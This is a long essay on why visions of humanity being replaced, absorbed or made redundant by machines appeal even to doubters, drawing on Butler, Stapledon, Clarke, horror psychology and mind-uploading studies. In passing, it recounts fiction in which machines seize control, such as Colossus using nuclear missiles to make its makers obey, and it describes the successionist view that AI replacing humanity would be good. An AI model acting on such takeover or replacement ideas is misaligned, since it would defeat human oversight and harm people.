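# Why visions of human obsolescence through machine intelligence attract people, including those who doubt them

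## What these visions say, and being drawn to one without believing it

An obsolescence vision is a story or proposal in which machine intelligence replaces humanity, absorbs it or makes it unnecessary. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea to the 1860s, when a few readers of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) connected evolution with the machines they could see making other machines in industrial towns. Novelists and scientists took up the idea, and by the 1930s American magazines were printing stories about machines that designed their own successors. Since the late 1970s, some roboticists and inventors have offered versions of it as forecasts.

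Many people are absorbed, moved, consoled or tempted by these futures even though they think them unlikely or impossible. An engineer may be sure that mind uploading, the hypothetical copying or transfer of a person's mind into a computer, will never work, and still find herself hoping for it.

Two views often accompany these visions. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the human limits of body, mind and lifespan. AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Both are opinions about what should happen, while an obsolescence vision describes what might happen. A transhumanist who wants to live for a thousand years may be appalled by the idea of AI replacing humanity, and a reader can love a novel about the last humans without holding either view.

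### Replacement, merger and comfortable redundancy

The visions take three main forms, which differ in who is left at the end.

In the first vision, machines replace people. The American writer John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932) ends with a machine as the only survivor on Earth, after invaders from another solar system wipe out humanity. As Taylor and Dorin recount, the last two humans comfort themselves that the machines are "the children of men" and will carry evolution on. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the same metaphor in the title of his non-fiction book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to work for people for a while, then go their own way like grown children as their makers faded out.

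In the second form, people merge with machines. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined this in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). After an ordinary life in the body, a person's brain would move into a mechanical housing with artificial senses and limbs, and brains could then link up into compound minds. Moravec proposed going further and copying the mind out of the brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought these ideas to a mass readership in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019), Moravec and Kurzweil both reason that computer hardware improves exponentially, so machines will reach human intelligence and soon far surpass it. People could then keep up only by moving their own intelligence into machines. The resulting society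 would spread through the universe, in what Moravec calls a "Mind Fire" and Kurzweil describes as the universe "waking up".

In the third form, people live on in comfort but are no longer needed. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), humanity lives underground in private rooms, physically feeble, while a global Machine supplies every bodily want. In another Campbell story, *The Machine* (1935), a thinking machine looks after a human-like race so well that they lose their intelligence and civility, and the machine eventually leaves them for their own good.

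One author may use more than one form. Moravec describes machines inheriting the world and people joining them by uploading. Bernal supposed that people who declined to leave their bodies might keep the Earth, perhaps as a zoo so well run that they would not notice they were in one.

### Samuel Butler, who would not say whether he meant it

The English writer Samuel Butler (1835–1902) developed a vision of human obsolescence over nine years and left his readers unsure what he thought of it. He read Darwin while living in New Zealand, and in June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, published a letter he had signed "Cellarius".

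In that letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler treats machinery as a new kingdom of life, following the mineral, vegetable and animal kingdoms and descending from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals. Machines are selected for their usefulness to people, which changes them much faster than natural selection changes living things. From this he concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He praises these successors as free of jealousy, avarice and regret, and says people will look up to them. Humans will become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and will probably be better off, since the machines will need people to build, feed and repair them. In the last paragraphs, however, he calls for the destruction of every machine, and adds that readers who object that this is impossible have admitted that they are already slaves.

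Butler jokes throughout. He assures his readers that eating meat has made sheep much happier, and he gives the little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe as an example of a rudimentary organ.

Two years later, Butler contradicted himself in the same newspaper. In *Lucubratio Ebria*, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), he attributes his thoughts to a late glass of whisky and says that "a previous correspondent", meaning himself, was mistaken to "animalise" machines and expect their triumph. He now argues that machines are extra limbs, and that a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

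Butler put both theories into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), but distanced himself further from them. Its narrator visits a country that has destroyed its machinery and translates the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do it. In the chapter *The Machines—Concluded*, the treatise-writer first gives the case for surrendering to machines. Slaves with good masters are tolerably happy, the change will be too gradual to hurt anyone's pride, and most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing at a lower price. He refutes none of this, replying only that he shrinks with horror from the thought of his race being surpassed, just as he would from the thought that his remote ancestors were anything but human. A reader who accepted Darwin, as Butler did, already believed that his remote ancestors were not human, so the comparison makes the treatise-writer's refusal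 look like a prejudice.

When reviewers took the chapters for an attack on Darwin, Butler wrote to him on 11 May 1872 to apologise. He called the theory that machines will supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it "for mere fun". He explained that he put it into the novel to show how easily a clever writer can make an absurd proposition plausible. His private target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), Bishop Joseph Butler's defence of Christianity. He had hidden this aim partly because the chapters were more amusing without explanation, and partly because people think harder about something enigmatic. A month later, in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he hinted at a "specious misuse of analogy" but still did not name the book.

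The letter is good evidence that Butler did not expect a machine takeover, though he had reason to play the idea down, since he was writing to a man he revered and feared he had offended. It also counts against Taylor and Dorin's reading that the fears expressed in *Erewhon* are Butler's own. But he kept working on the idea for years, even though he thought it absurd. In the preface to the 1901 revised edition, he says he rewrote and enlarged the 1863 letter twice before it reached the novel. He also says there that the rival view, of machines as limbs, led him to a biological theory he believed "quite sound".

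The biologist J. B. S. Haldane was more open about the same practice. His story "The Last Judgment" follows humanity's engineered descendants to Venus, forty million years from now. According to *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited* in The New Atlantis, Haldane explained that one can put the implications of a view into a myth "without necessarily accepting" it. His example was the view that events serve great ends which people can only guess at.

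### Ease and obsolescence as a pair

Butler's letter moves from comfort to alarm while describing the same future. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal found this mix of hope and fear across the literature. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
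|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn against us |

What mediates between each hope and its fear, in their account, is control. Ease and obsolescence can describe the same afternoon, on which machines do all the work. Whether it is a holiday or a dismissal depends on who arranged it and whether the people could go back. (Obsolescence here means redundancy, which is narrower than its meaning in "obsolescence vision".)

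Public reactions depend a good deal on the wording. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal put all eight ideas to a representative sample of people in the UK. Among those who had heard of AI, 29% were excited and 13% concerned about computers making life easier by doing more tasks, while 8% were excited and 51% concerned about machines replacing the need for humans. Part of that gap comes from the question about replacement, which covered relationships and socialising as well as jobs. The researchers attribute this overlap with alienation to an oversight.

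The scheme includes replacement by machines only as a fear, in the form of an uprising, and leaves out its appeal. Campbell's last two humans find comfort in their replacement, and Butler's Cellarius admires his successors before he declares war on them. Present-day successionists openly argue for replacement.

### Five things a person may doubt

"I don't believe it" can mean several things, because an obsolescence vision usually combines at least five claims:

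- Machines will surpass people in intellectual ability.
- A mind can be uploaded.
- Machines can be conscious.
- Machines will in fact replace people.
- Their doing so would be good.

Doubt that machines will surpass people has weakened a great deal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) described how about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. But machines do not yet lead in every kind of work. The AI company Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its best public model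 reached professional standard on 41.3% of a set of real freelance projects.

None of this settles the other four claims. A machine's ability to prove theorems is not evidence that a scanned brain would wake up as the original person, or that the machine feels anything. Machines could also surpass people without replacing them. Butler's machines are superior in every way but keep their humans because they cannot reproduce without them. His treatise-writer promises people a good life only while they remain "profitable to the machines", so the promise would lapse once machines no longer needed people. Whether replacement would be good is a moral question that forecasts cannot settle.

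The claim about consciousness already had a careful defence in 1872. In the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, Butler's treatise-writer points out that an observer of the young, molten Earth would have denied that consciousness could ever arise there, and would have been wrong. He then considers behaviour that looks mechanical, such as a plant closing on a fly. If it involves some consciousness, the more advanced machines may have the germ of it too. If it involves none, conscious humans descend from unconscious things, and conscious machines might do the same. The argument shows at most that machine consciousness is possible, not how likely it is. It also relies on treating successive machine designs as a line of descent, the sort of analogy Butler privately thought specious.

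The same doubt can also affect these visions differently. Someone who thinks uploading is impossible cannot hope to survive as software but can still think replacement likely. Someone else may expect replacement and dread it because they think machines can never feel anything.

### Four kinds of attraction

"Attraction" needs the same treatment, since it covers at least four responses, and they stand in different relations to belief.

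Enjoying a vision means taking pleasure in the story or the thought of it. People can do this without believing the vision at all, just as they can enjoy a ghost story without believing in ghosts. Butler's "mere fun" is an example.

Wishing means wanting the vision, or some part of it, to come true. People can wish for things they know are impossible. Butler's treatise-writer mentions in passing the "ardent soul" who may curse his fate "that he was not born a vapour-engine".

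Being consoled by a vision means feeling better about something, often death or the state of the world, because of it. Disbelief is more puzzling here, because it is hard to see how a future can comfort someone who is certain it will not arrive. Either such people give it a small chance, or imagining it comforts them even though they don't believe in it.

Approving of the outcome means judging that it would be good or acceptable if it happened. A person can therefore approve of it while believing it has no chance of happening.

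Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's survey hints that people's feelings about a possible future may not match how likely they think it is. The idea that AI might let people live forever excited 25% of respondents and concerned 21%, yet only 19% thought it likely and 28% thought it unlikely. The published totals do not show whether any of the excited respondents were also doubters, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

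What causes one kind of attraction may not cause another. Awe at something vast may explain why people enjoy films about machine takeovers, but not why anyone would think a takeover right. Grief may make a widower wish for uploading without making him approve of a world without humans. Evidence that a motive produces enjoyment is therefore not evidence that it produces approval, though writers on this subject often treat it as if it were.

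Explaining an attraction also does not show that the vision is false. Even if every hope for mind uploading came from fear of death, whether uploading is possible would still depend on brains and computers. Geraci and Robinson hold that Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, but that has no bearing on how fast hardware improves. Such an explanation can, however, reduce the weight of someone's conviction as evidence. If a man would have believed in uploading whether or not it was feasible, because he could not bear the thought of dying, his belief gives nobody else a reason to share it, though his arguments may still be good. The same holds for people who reject these visions. We can learn something about Butler's treatise-writer from his horror at being surpassed, but not whether it will happen.

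## The pleasures of fear and awe

People can enjoy visions of human obsolescence without believing them. It is puzzling that they feel anything about events they know are unreal, and also that they like the feeling even though the events are terrible.

### Being moved by what one knows is unreal

The philosopher Colin Radford raised the first puzzle in *How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?* (1975). Suppose a man tells you a harrowing story about his sister, then admits that he has no sister and made it all up. Your distress will vanish, because it depended on your believing him. Yet people who have never believed in Anna Karenina weep for her. Philosophers call this the paradox of fiction, and usually present it as three statements that cannot all be true:

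- People feel real emotions about characters and events they know are invented.
- A person can feel a real emotion about something only if she believes it exists.
- People do not believe that invented characters and events exist.

Radford could find no way out. He concluded that being moved by fiction is natural but incoherent.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), an American defence computer links up with its Soviet counterpart, and the two use nuclear missiles to make their creators obey. A reader who is certain that no machine could ever take over may still feel anxious for Charles Forbin, the scientist who built the American machine. By Radford's reasoning she is doubly incoherent, because she thinks the story is impossible as well as untrue. She might reply that she is afraid of the missiles, which do exist. Radford rejected a similar reply because readers weep for Anna Karenina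 herself and not for unhappy wives in general, and this reader is likewise worried about Forbin.

Kendall Walton, an American philosopher, denied the first statement in *Fearing Fictions* (1978) and later in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990). His example is Charles, who watches a film about a green slime, clutches his chair as the slime oozes towards the camera and says afterwards that he was terrified. But Charles never thinks of running out of the cinema or calling the police, so Walton argues that he does not literally fear the slime. His racing heart and tight muscles, which Walton calls quasi-fear, are part of a game of make-believe in which the slime is coming for him. Ruth plays a similar game with her novel. Within the game she can be afraid for Forbin despite her disbelief, just as a child can run screaming from a father he knows is only pretending to be a monster.

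Walton's account explains why Ruth does not get up and unplug her computer, but it explains less well why fear can continue after the game has stopped. The 2019 review *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?* describes an analysis of 530 papers in which students wrote about their experiences of horror films. About 46% reported disturbed sleep afterwards and 75% reported anxiety. A student lying awake after *Poltergeist* has stopped playing the game but is still afraid. The account also explains less about responses to non-fiction. Moravec's *Mind Children* is a forecast, and a reader who rejects a forecast has no obvious game to play with it, though it may still give her a chill.

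Noël Carroll denied the second statement instead. In *The Philosophy of Horror* (1990), he argues that a thought can frighten people who do not believe it. Someone standing well back from a cliff edge can imagine falling and shudder. On this view, Ruth's fear is real, and the thought of Colossus causes it even though she doesn't believe it. The same explanation works for Moravec's forecast. But it doesn't explain why only some thoughts frighten people, since Ruth can also imagine that her ceiling is about to fall in and feel nothing.

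Tamar Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2008) helps explain that gap. Her best-known example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass-floored walkway over the canyon. Visitors believe that the glass will hold, or they would not step onto it, yet many tremble. Gendler calls this automatic response an alief. It combines an impression (a long way down), a feeling (dread) and an urge to act (get off). It arises by association and can persist whatever the person believes. Jones's description of a hidden intelligence that listens to everything may set off a similar alief in Ruth. Because an alief is not a judgement, it would not contradict her belief in the way that troubled Radford.

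Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino doubt that aliefs are a separate kind of mental state. In *Aliefs Don't Exist, Though Some of Their Relatives Do* (2012), they argue that more familiar states can explain the same behavior. Even if they are right, people do respond to things they have firmly judged to be harmless. Carroll's account most simply explains how a doubter can be afraid at all, but Gendler's better explains why the fear can continue after the reader finishes the book.

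### Why fear can please

None of this explains why Ruth enjoys herself. She could be terrified and miserable.

Curiosity may partly explain the attraction. *Choosing the negative*, by the psychologist Suzanne Oosterwijk (2017), tested how often people choose to look at death, violence or harm when they could look at something else. In the first two studies, students at the University of Amsterdam saw two small images for two seconds and picked one to view at full size. In the third, they chose between short written descriptions, such as firemen carrying a dead woman and friends carrying a smiling friend. The table gives the share of choices that went to the negative image.

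| Choice | Study 1 (50 students) | Study 2 (50 students) | Study 3 (73 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a violent or deadly scene, or a neutral image | 62% | 58% | 67% |
| People in a violent or deadly scene, or a positive image | not tested | 43% | 47% |
| Close-up of injury or death, or a neutral image | 43% | 36% | 35% |
| Threatening animal, or a neutral image | 35% | 39% | not tested |

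The students preferred scenes of people in trouble to neutral images in all three studies, though the result in Study 2 was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They did not prefer close-ups of mutilation or attacking animals. Those who chose more negative images tended to rate such images as more interesting but not more intense, which counts against the idea that they simply wanted a thrill. Oosterwijk suggests that a scene with several people in it raises questions about what happened and what will happen next. If so, a story about the fall of humanity should hold people's interest, since it keeps raising such questions. Carroll had made a related point about monsters, arguing that people want to find out what they are because they do not fit existing categories. A thinking machine also fits these categories badly, since it is part object and part person.

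People may choose to look at something without enjoying it, and Oosterwijk herself separates wanting from liking. A field study at Dystopia Haunted House, a Danish attraction, provides better evidence about enjoyment. Visitors there walk through a series of rooms while costumed actors frighten them, according to The Psychologist. Marc Malmdorf Andersen and his colleagues at Aarhus University fitted 110 visitors aged 12 to 57 with heart-rate monitors, filmed them at the most frightening points and questioned them about the experience. *Playing With Fear* reports that enjoyment was greatest at moderate levels of fear and lower when fear was weaker or stronger. Large swings in heart rate accompanied more fear, while enjoyment peaked at a moderate level of small, rapid fluctuations. A member of the same laboratory, writing in Anglo Files (2023), notes that people had usually assumed that scarier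 was better. All the participants had chosen to visit a haunted house, so the relationship between fear and enjoyment may be different for people who avoid them.

The psychologist Paul Rozin calls this sort of pleasure benign masochism. *Notes to Paradox of Tragedy* (Gilmore, 2025) describes it as having two stages. An experience causes negative and positive responses together, and the person then enjoys the mixture because she has some distance from its cause. Chilli pepper is the standard example. The mouth reacts as if it were injured, and the eater, knowing that it isn't, comes to enjoy the mismatch. Rozin's group points out that dogs and pigs in rural Mexico regularly eat chilli in human leftovers without coming to prefer it, which suggests that the pleasure requires a human sort of reflection.

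Rozin and his colleagues asked 243 American students and 147 online participants to rate how much they liked 29 unpleasant-sounding things, from sad music to the burn of spicy food. Thrill rides scored 56.5 out of 100 on average, and sad music 47.6. They also asked some of the online participants whether their favourite roller coaster was the scariest one they could tolerate. Of those who answered, 59% said it was, as did 82% of those who strongly liked thrill rides. By this measure, enjoyment peaks just below the most fear people can bear, which is higher than "middling" suggests. Both findings may still hold if the Danish haunted house pushed some of its visitors past their limit.

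Benign masochism suits a doubter like Ruth, because she already believes the danger is false. Even so, people seem to enjoy frightening scenes more when the scenes are convincing, whatever they believe about the subject in general. In *The role of excitement and enjoyment through subjective evaluation of horror film*, Kiss, Deak and colleagues (2024) showed 558 people ten short clips from horror films. The more real participants judged the scenes to be, the more they enjoyed them, and whether they believed in the paranormal made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence about belief, because the researchers recruited largely through film groups and only two of the ten clips were about ghosts and spirits. But all the participants knew they were watching films, so doubt about the subject was not their only possible source of safety.

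Miller, White and Scrivner (2024), in *Surfing uncertainty with screams*, try to explain the middle peak with predictive processing, the theory that the brain predicts what the senses will register next and corrects itself when it is wrong. On this account, people feel good when they reduce their errors faster than expected and bad when they do so more slowly. They are therefore drawn to situations that are neither boring nor baffling, where they can learn the most. Horror films create such situations on purpose. Before a jump scare, music and camera work signal that something is coming without revealing when, and sometimes nothing comes. Familiar conventions, such as the capable young woman who survives to the end, keep the rest of the film predictable. Miller and colleagues add that the brain treats a fictional scene as improbable rather than untrue, so people can still learn from it.

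Miller and colleagues offer a theory without new data, and it relies heavily on predators to explain what frightens people. They observe that monsters have claws and teeth and hunt by ambush, and they compare the teeth and roar of a chainsaw to those of a large carnivore. Colossus, a computer sealed inside a mountain, has no claws or teeth. Either machines without bodies frighten people less, or uncertainty about what a hidden mind will do next is enough to frighten them.

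Relief at the end cannot be the whole explanation either. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?* describes an early experiment in which suspense increased viewers' appreciation of programmes with a resolved ending and, to a lesser extent, of those without one. This is relevant to obsolescence visions because they often end badly for all humans.

### Frightening stories as rehearsal

Some psychologists think people enjoy frightening stories because the stories are useful. A disaster film lets viewers practise handling their fear, and see how other people might behave, at almost no risk. *Pandemic practice* (Scrivner, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea during the COVID-19 pandemic by asking 310 Americans in April 2020 which kinds of film they liked, how they were coping and how well prepared they had been. The analysis controlled for age, sex, income, personality and general enjoyment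 of films.

Horror fans reported less distress. Fans of "prepper" films, the researchers' term for films about zombies, alien invasions and the apocalypse, reported less distress and better preparation, though the associations were small (regression coefficients of −0.11 and 0.11). People who had seen several pandemic films said they were better prepared than people who had never seen one. Morbid curiosity fit the rehearsal idea less well. Morbidly curious people had watched more pandemic films and reported more positive experiences during the outbreak, but they were no less distressed and no better prepared.

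The study was correlational, and people who don't upset easily may be more willing to watch horror. Participants also rated their own preparedness. Coltan Scrivner, who also worked on the predictive-processing paper, says in PsyPost's *Horror fandom linked to reduced psychological distress amid the COVID-19 pandemic* that the study does not show anything about the mechanism. Even if rehearsal works for pandemics, it depends on the story resembling the event. Epidemiologists know roughly what a pandemic looks like, but people who watch films to prepare for a machine takeover may be rehearsing for something quite different from what happens.

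### The sublime and the need for safety

Besides suspense, many readers of obsolescence visions remember a sense of scale. Philosophers call this the sublime, the mixed pleasure and fear that people feel before something overwhelmingly large or powerful. In *A Philosophical Enquiry into the Origin of Our Ideas of the Sublime and Beautiful* (1757), Edmund Burke traced it to terror at a distance. He wrote that danger is simply terrible when it presses too close, but can be delightful from further off. Vastness, darkness and power can all have this effect.

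In his remarks on power, Burke says that an ox is immensely strong but not grand, because it is useful and harmless, while a bull is grand because its strength can destroy. By the same reasoning, a computer that runs the payroll is not grand, but it becomes grand in a story where it stops obeying.

Burke also thought that safety makes delight in danger possible but does not cause it. Nobody can take delight in a danger while it is about to kill them, but once they are safe, something else has to produce the delight.

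Immanuel Kant tried to explain why overwhelming things can give pleasure in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He described two forms of the sublime. In the mathematical sublime, a person faces something too large to take in as a whole. The failure is unpleasant, but it makes her aware that her reason can form the idea of infinity even though her imagination cannot picture it, and this awareness pleases her. In the dynamical sublime, she faces a power that could crush her, such as a volcano or a hurricane. If she is safe, she can recognise that it could kill her but could not make her abandon her moral principles, even to save her life. Kant says that someone who is actually afraid cannot make this judgement.

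Kant's explanation works less well for superior minds. His spectator recovers her dignity through reason, which a volcano does not have. A superintelligent machine would have reason too, and more of it. A Kantian can reply that dignity comes from being able to act morally, not from being the most intelligent. But in some of these stories the machines are also morally better than people, like Cellarius's successors, who are free of jealousy and avarice. Readers who enjoy such stories are unlikely to be enjoying a renewed sense of human superiority. Burke's simpler account, that people enjoy great power seen from a safe distance, explains their enjoyment better.

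### Awe, Stapledon and Clarke

The psychologists Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt proposed in *Approaching Awe, a Moral, Spiritual, and Aesthetic Emotion* (2003) that awe has two components. The first is perceived vastness, the sense that something is much greater than oneself, in size or in another respect such as ability or authority. The second is a need for accommodation, meaning that the thing does not fit a person's existing understanding, which has to change to make room for it. By this definition, awe may include fear but does not require it, and the spectator need not prove superior to the thing that inspires it. A machine far more intelligent than any human would meet both conditions.

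Awe also tends to make people feel small, an effect psychologists call the "small self". Yang Bai and colleagues, in *Awe, the Diminished Self, and Collective Engagement* (2017), asked more than 1,100 travellers to draw themselves. Those at a viewpoint in Yosemite National Park drew smaller figures than those at Fisherman's Wharf, a tourist district in San Francisco. Paul Piff and colleagues, in *Awe, the Small Self, and Prosocial Behavior* (2015), had 90 students look for a minute at either a grove of very tall eucalyptus trees or a tall building nearby. When an experimenter then dropped some pens, the students who had looked at the trees picked up more of them.

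Feeling small might be a relief, since one's worries shrink too. Piff's students became more helpful to the person in front of them, which is, if anything, evidence against the idea that people who feel insignificant next to a vast mind will care less about whether humanity survives. But the students were looking at trees, which do not threaten to replace anyone as intelligent machines might.

The English novelist Olaf Stapledon produced awe by changing the scale of time in *Last and First Men* (1930), which follows eighteen human species over two billion years. The early chapters describe nations and wars that a reader of 1930 would recognise. Then the pace quickens until whole civilisations come and go within a paragraph. In one episode, the Third Men build enormous living brains, house them in turrets and keep them alive with machinery. These Great Brains enslave and destroy their makers,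 then recognise their own limitations and design another species to succeed them. Stapledon reports all this in a calm, detached tone. In the last pages, the final humans, facing extinction on Neptune, look back on "this brief music that is man" with gratitude.

The book's narrator is one of these last humans, who is sending the story back through the mind of a twentieth-century author. In a joke about belief, the narrator explains that the author thinks he is writing fiction and does not believe any of it. In his preface, Stapledon describes the book as an attempt at myth, not prophecy, much as Haldane described "The Last Judgment".

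Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937) enlarges the scale again, making the two billion years of the earlier book a minor episode in the history of the cosmos. The narrator joins his mind with those of other beings until they form a single cosmic mind, which briefly encounters its creator. He then returns to the hill near his house where he started. The reader also comes close to something immense and ends up safely at home.

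Arthur C. Clarke found *Last and First Men* in a library as a boy and later said it had influenced him more than any other book. In his novel *Childhood's End* (1953), aliens bring peace and plenty to Earth, and humanity's last children then merge into a vast collective mind and leave the planet. One man stays behind and describes Earth's destruction. Although the collective mind is not a machine, the novel evokes the same emotions as machine stories do, combining the parents' loss with a magnificence that the reader can glimpse but not understand. The first edition carried a notice that the opinions in the book were not the author's.

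Clarke came closer to endorsing machine successors in "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of his non-fiction book *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He expected intelligent machines to supersede people and saw no reason to regret this, because having been a bridge to something greater would be a noble purpose. Readers can admire that image without sharing his forecast, and its grandeur is no evidence that people should agree to be superseded.

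### Watching the world end

Susan Sontag was more suspicious of such pleasures. *Marrying the Monster* (Tesoro, 2021) describes her as one of the first critics to take the popularity of 1950s disaster and monster films seriously. In "The Imagination of Disaster" (1965), she argued that science fiction films are about disaster, not science. She wrote that people lived under two threats, "unremitting banality and inconceivable terror" (quoted in Slate's *Nuclear Monster Movies*, 2013). In her view, the films helped with both by giving viewers an escape from dull lives and getting them used to the thought of mass death.

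In *Media MA student reflects on media spectacle and crisis*, McAreavey (2021) notes that part of the escape is release from normal obligations. People don't have to go to work, for example, when a monster is destroying their city. Sontag also noticed a fear of depersonalisation in the films, where the danger now lay in people's capacity to become machines.

Sontag thought this comfort had a drawback. According to The Other Journal (2010), she saw the films as the emblem of an "inadequate response" to real terrors and complained that they encouraged "a strange apathy" about radiation and destruction. But she was interpreting the films and did not study their viewers. The pandemic survey gives her little support, since fans of apocalyptic films said they were better prepared than other people. Stocking a cupboard is a private response, however, and her complaint was about how people face a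 danger they share. Separate experiments have tested whether stories change what people think about real dangers.

Burke saw that enjoying a disaster is different from wanting one. He wrote that nobody is so wicked as to wish to see London destroyed by fire or earthquake, even from a safe distance. But if it happened, crowds would come to look at the ruins, including people who had never cared to see the city in its glory. Similarly, Ruth's enjoyment of *Colossus* doesn't mean she would welcome the machine.

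Of the attractions of imagining humanity's end, release from obligations comes closest to a real wish. A tired office worker may half hope on a Sunday night that something will make it impossible to go to work on Monday. But he wants a holiday, and an ordinary one would presumably satisfy him.

The experiments cannot show how often people who enjoy imagining a future come to want it. Oosterwijk used photographs of real suffering, Andersen a haunted house, Kiss horror clips and Piff trees, and none of them asked participants what they wanted to happen in the world. At most, their results make it plausible that people can enjoy machine futures without believing in them.

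### When the danger seems closer

Ruth is safe in several ways. She can close the book, she knows that Jones invented the story, and she is convinced that nothing like it could happen. Of these, only her conviction depends on what AI can do, and it is getting harder to maintain as AI improves. If she gives it up, she may enjoy the novel less.

People can at least stay interested in films about a threat when the threat is real. Miller and colleagues recount that *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a deadly virus, became one of the ten most rented films in 2020. In April of that year, 187 of the 310 participants in the survey by Scrivner and colleagues said they were at least slightly interested in pandemic films. Some of them may have been looking for information rather than fun, and the survey did not ask whether they enjoyed what they watched.

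The haunted-house results suggest that enjoyment peaks at a moderate level of fear. If machine takeovers came to seem possible, someone who used to find films about them too silly to be frightening might enjoy them more, while someone who already found them as frightening as she could stand would enjoy them less. This assumes that fear affects enjoyment of films about AI as it does in haunted houses, which remains to be tested.

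Awe may be harder to sustain than suspense. In *The Dark Side of the Sublime* (2017), Amie Gordon and colleagues found that awe at threatening things brings more fear and feelings of powerlessness than other awe, and does less for well-being. Stapledon set his last humans two billion years after his readers' time. A forecast that humans will lose control within a reader's lifetime may still describe something vast, but it removes the distance that Burke and Kant thought she needed to enjoy it.

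## Fear of death and the promise of uploaded minds

People enjoy suspense and awe when they feel safe from what frightens them, but nobody is safe from death. Mind uploading appears to offer a way to escape it, so fear of death may explain why some people hope uploading will work even though they doubt it ever will.

### How terror management theory works

The American psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed terror management theory in 1986. They drew on the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who had argued in *The Denial of Death* (1973) that much of human culture exists to keep the thought of dying at bay. The theory has four steps:

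1. People want to go on living, as other animals do, but they also know that they will die.
2. This knowledge would fill them with terror if they had no defence against it.
3. Their defence is a worldview, a shared account of what the world is like and how to live well in it. It promises some kind of survival to people who meet its standards.
4. People who believe in their worldview, and think they meet its standards, feel protected. They therefore defend it, especially when something reminds them of death.

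*Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes two forms the promised survival can take. Literal survival means the person continues to exist, in heaven, through reincarnation or through medicine that stops ageing. Symbolic survival means something connected to the person outlasts them, such as their children, their work, their nation or other people's memories of them.

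Uploading offers literal survival, as resurrection does. The body dies and the person wakes up in a computer. Machine heirs offer symbolic survival. Moravec's "mind children", for example, would preserve human knowledge after every human had died.

In the theory, protection from the fear of death depends on belief, so someone who is certain that uploading is impossible should get none from the prospect of being uploaded. She may still get some from the thought that machines will preserve what people have learned.

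### The scientist who uploads himself

Most of the evidence on how ordinary people judge uploading comes from a University of Helsinki group led by the psychologist Michael Laakasuo. Participants in its studies read a short story and then judged the main character. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) includes the full text of the story.

The story takes place in 2050. Henry Willington, a 42-year-old neuroscientist who programs in his spare time, believes he can transfer a human mind to a computer. Permits for human experiments would take too long, so he tries it on himself. He injects a swarm of cell-sized machines, which travel to his brain and study one cell at a time. The computer builds a simulation of each cell, and a machine controlled by that simulation then takes the cell's place. Once the machines have replaced the whole brain, the computer disconnects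 them. Henry's body collapses, "and he awakens inside the computer".

The researchers took the procedure from Moravec because it destroys the brain as it goes, so readers don't have to decide which of two Henrys is the real one.

Participants then answered nine questions on a scale from 1 to 7, including how moral, acceptable or appealing Henry's decision was, whether it made them angry, whether he deserved punishment and whether the law should forbid what he did. The researchers reversed the scores on the four questions that measured disapproval and averaged all nine, so a higher number means more approval.

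These questions don't directly measure whether people want to be uploaded. Only the one about appeal comes close, and none is about whether participants would do it themselves. Participants who long to be uploaded might still mark Henry down for experimenting without a permit, and others with no wish to follow him might think he may do as he likes with his own brain. Henry acts out of curiosity, and living forever never comes up in the story, so if fear of death affects the answers, participants must have made that connection themselves.

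The studies reveal even less about belief. The transfer works in the story, and none of the group's three papers on uploading reports asking participants whether it could work in reality. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) state in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* that they measured moral approval, which differs from agreeing that a technology is realistic. Their results therefore cannot distinguish people who expect uploading from people who like the idea but think it impossible.

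Laakasuo himself says in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021) that scientists have already uploaded a mouse's cortex and that it is "just a matter of time" before dogs, chimpanzees and humans follow. The 2023 paper describes the mouse work more cautiously, as a "first draft" of a digital map of the connections in the cortex.

### Who approves of Henry

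The first of the three papers, *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018), covers 952 people in four samples: 268 Americans recruited online, two groups of visitors to a public library in Espoo, near Helsinki (160 and 221 people), and 303 members of Finnish student associations. In all four samples, science fiction fans approved of Henry more than other people did, and people who cared about moral purity, which includes decency and chastity, approved less.

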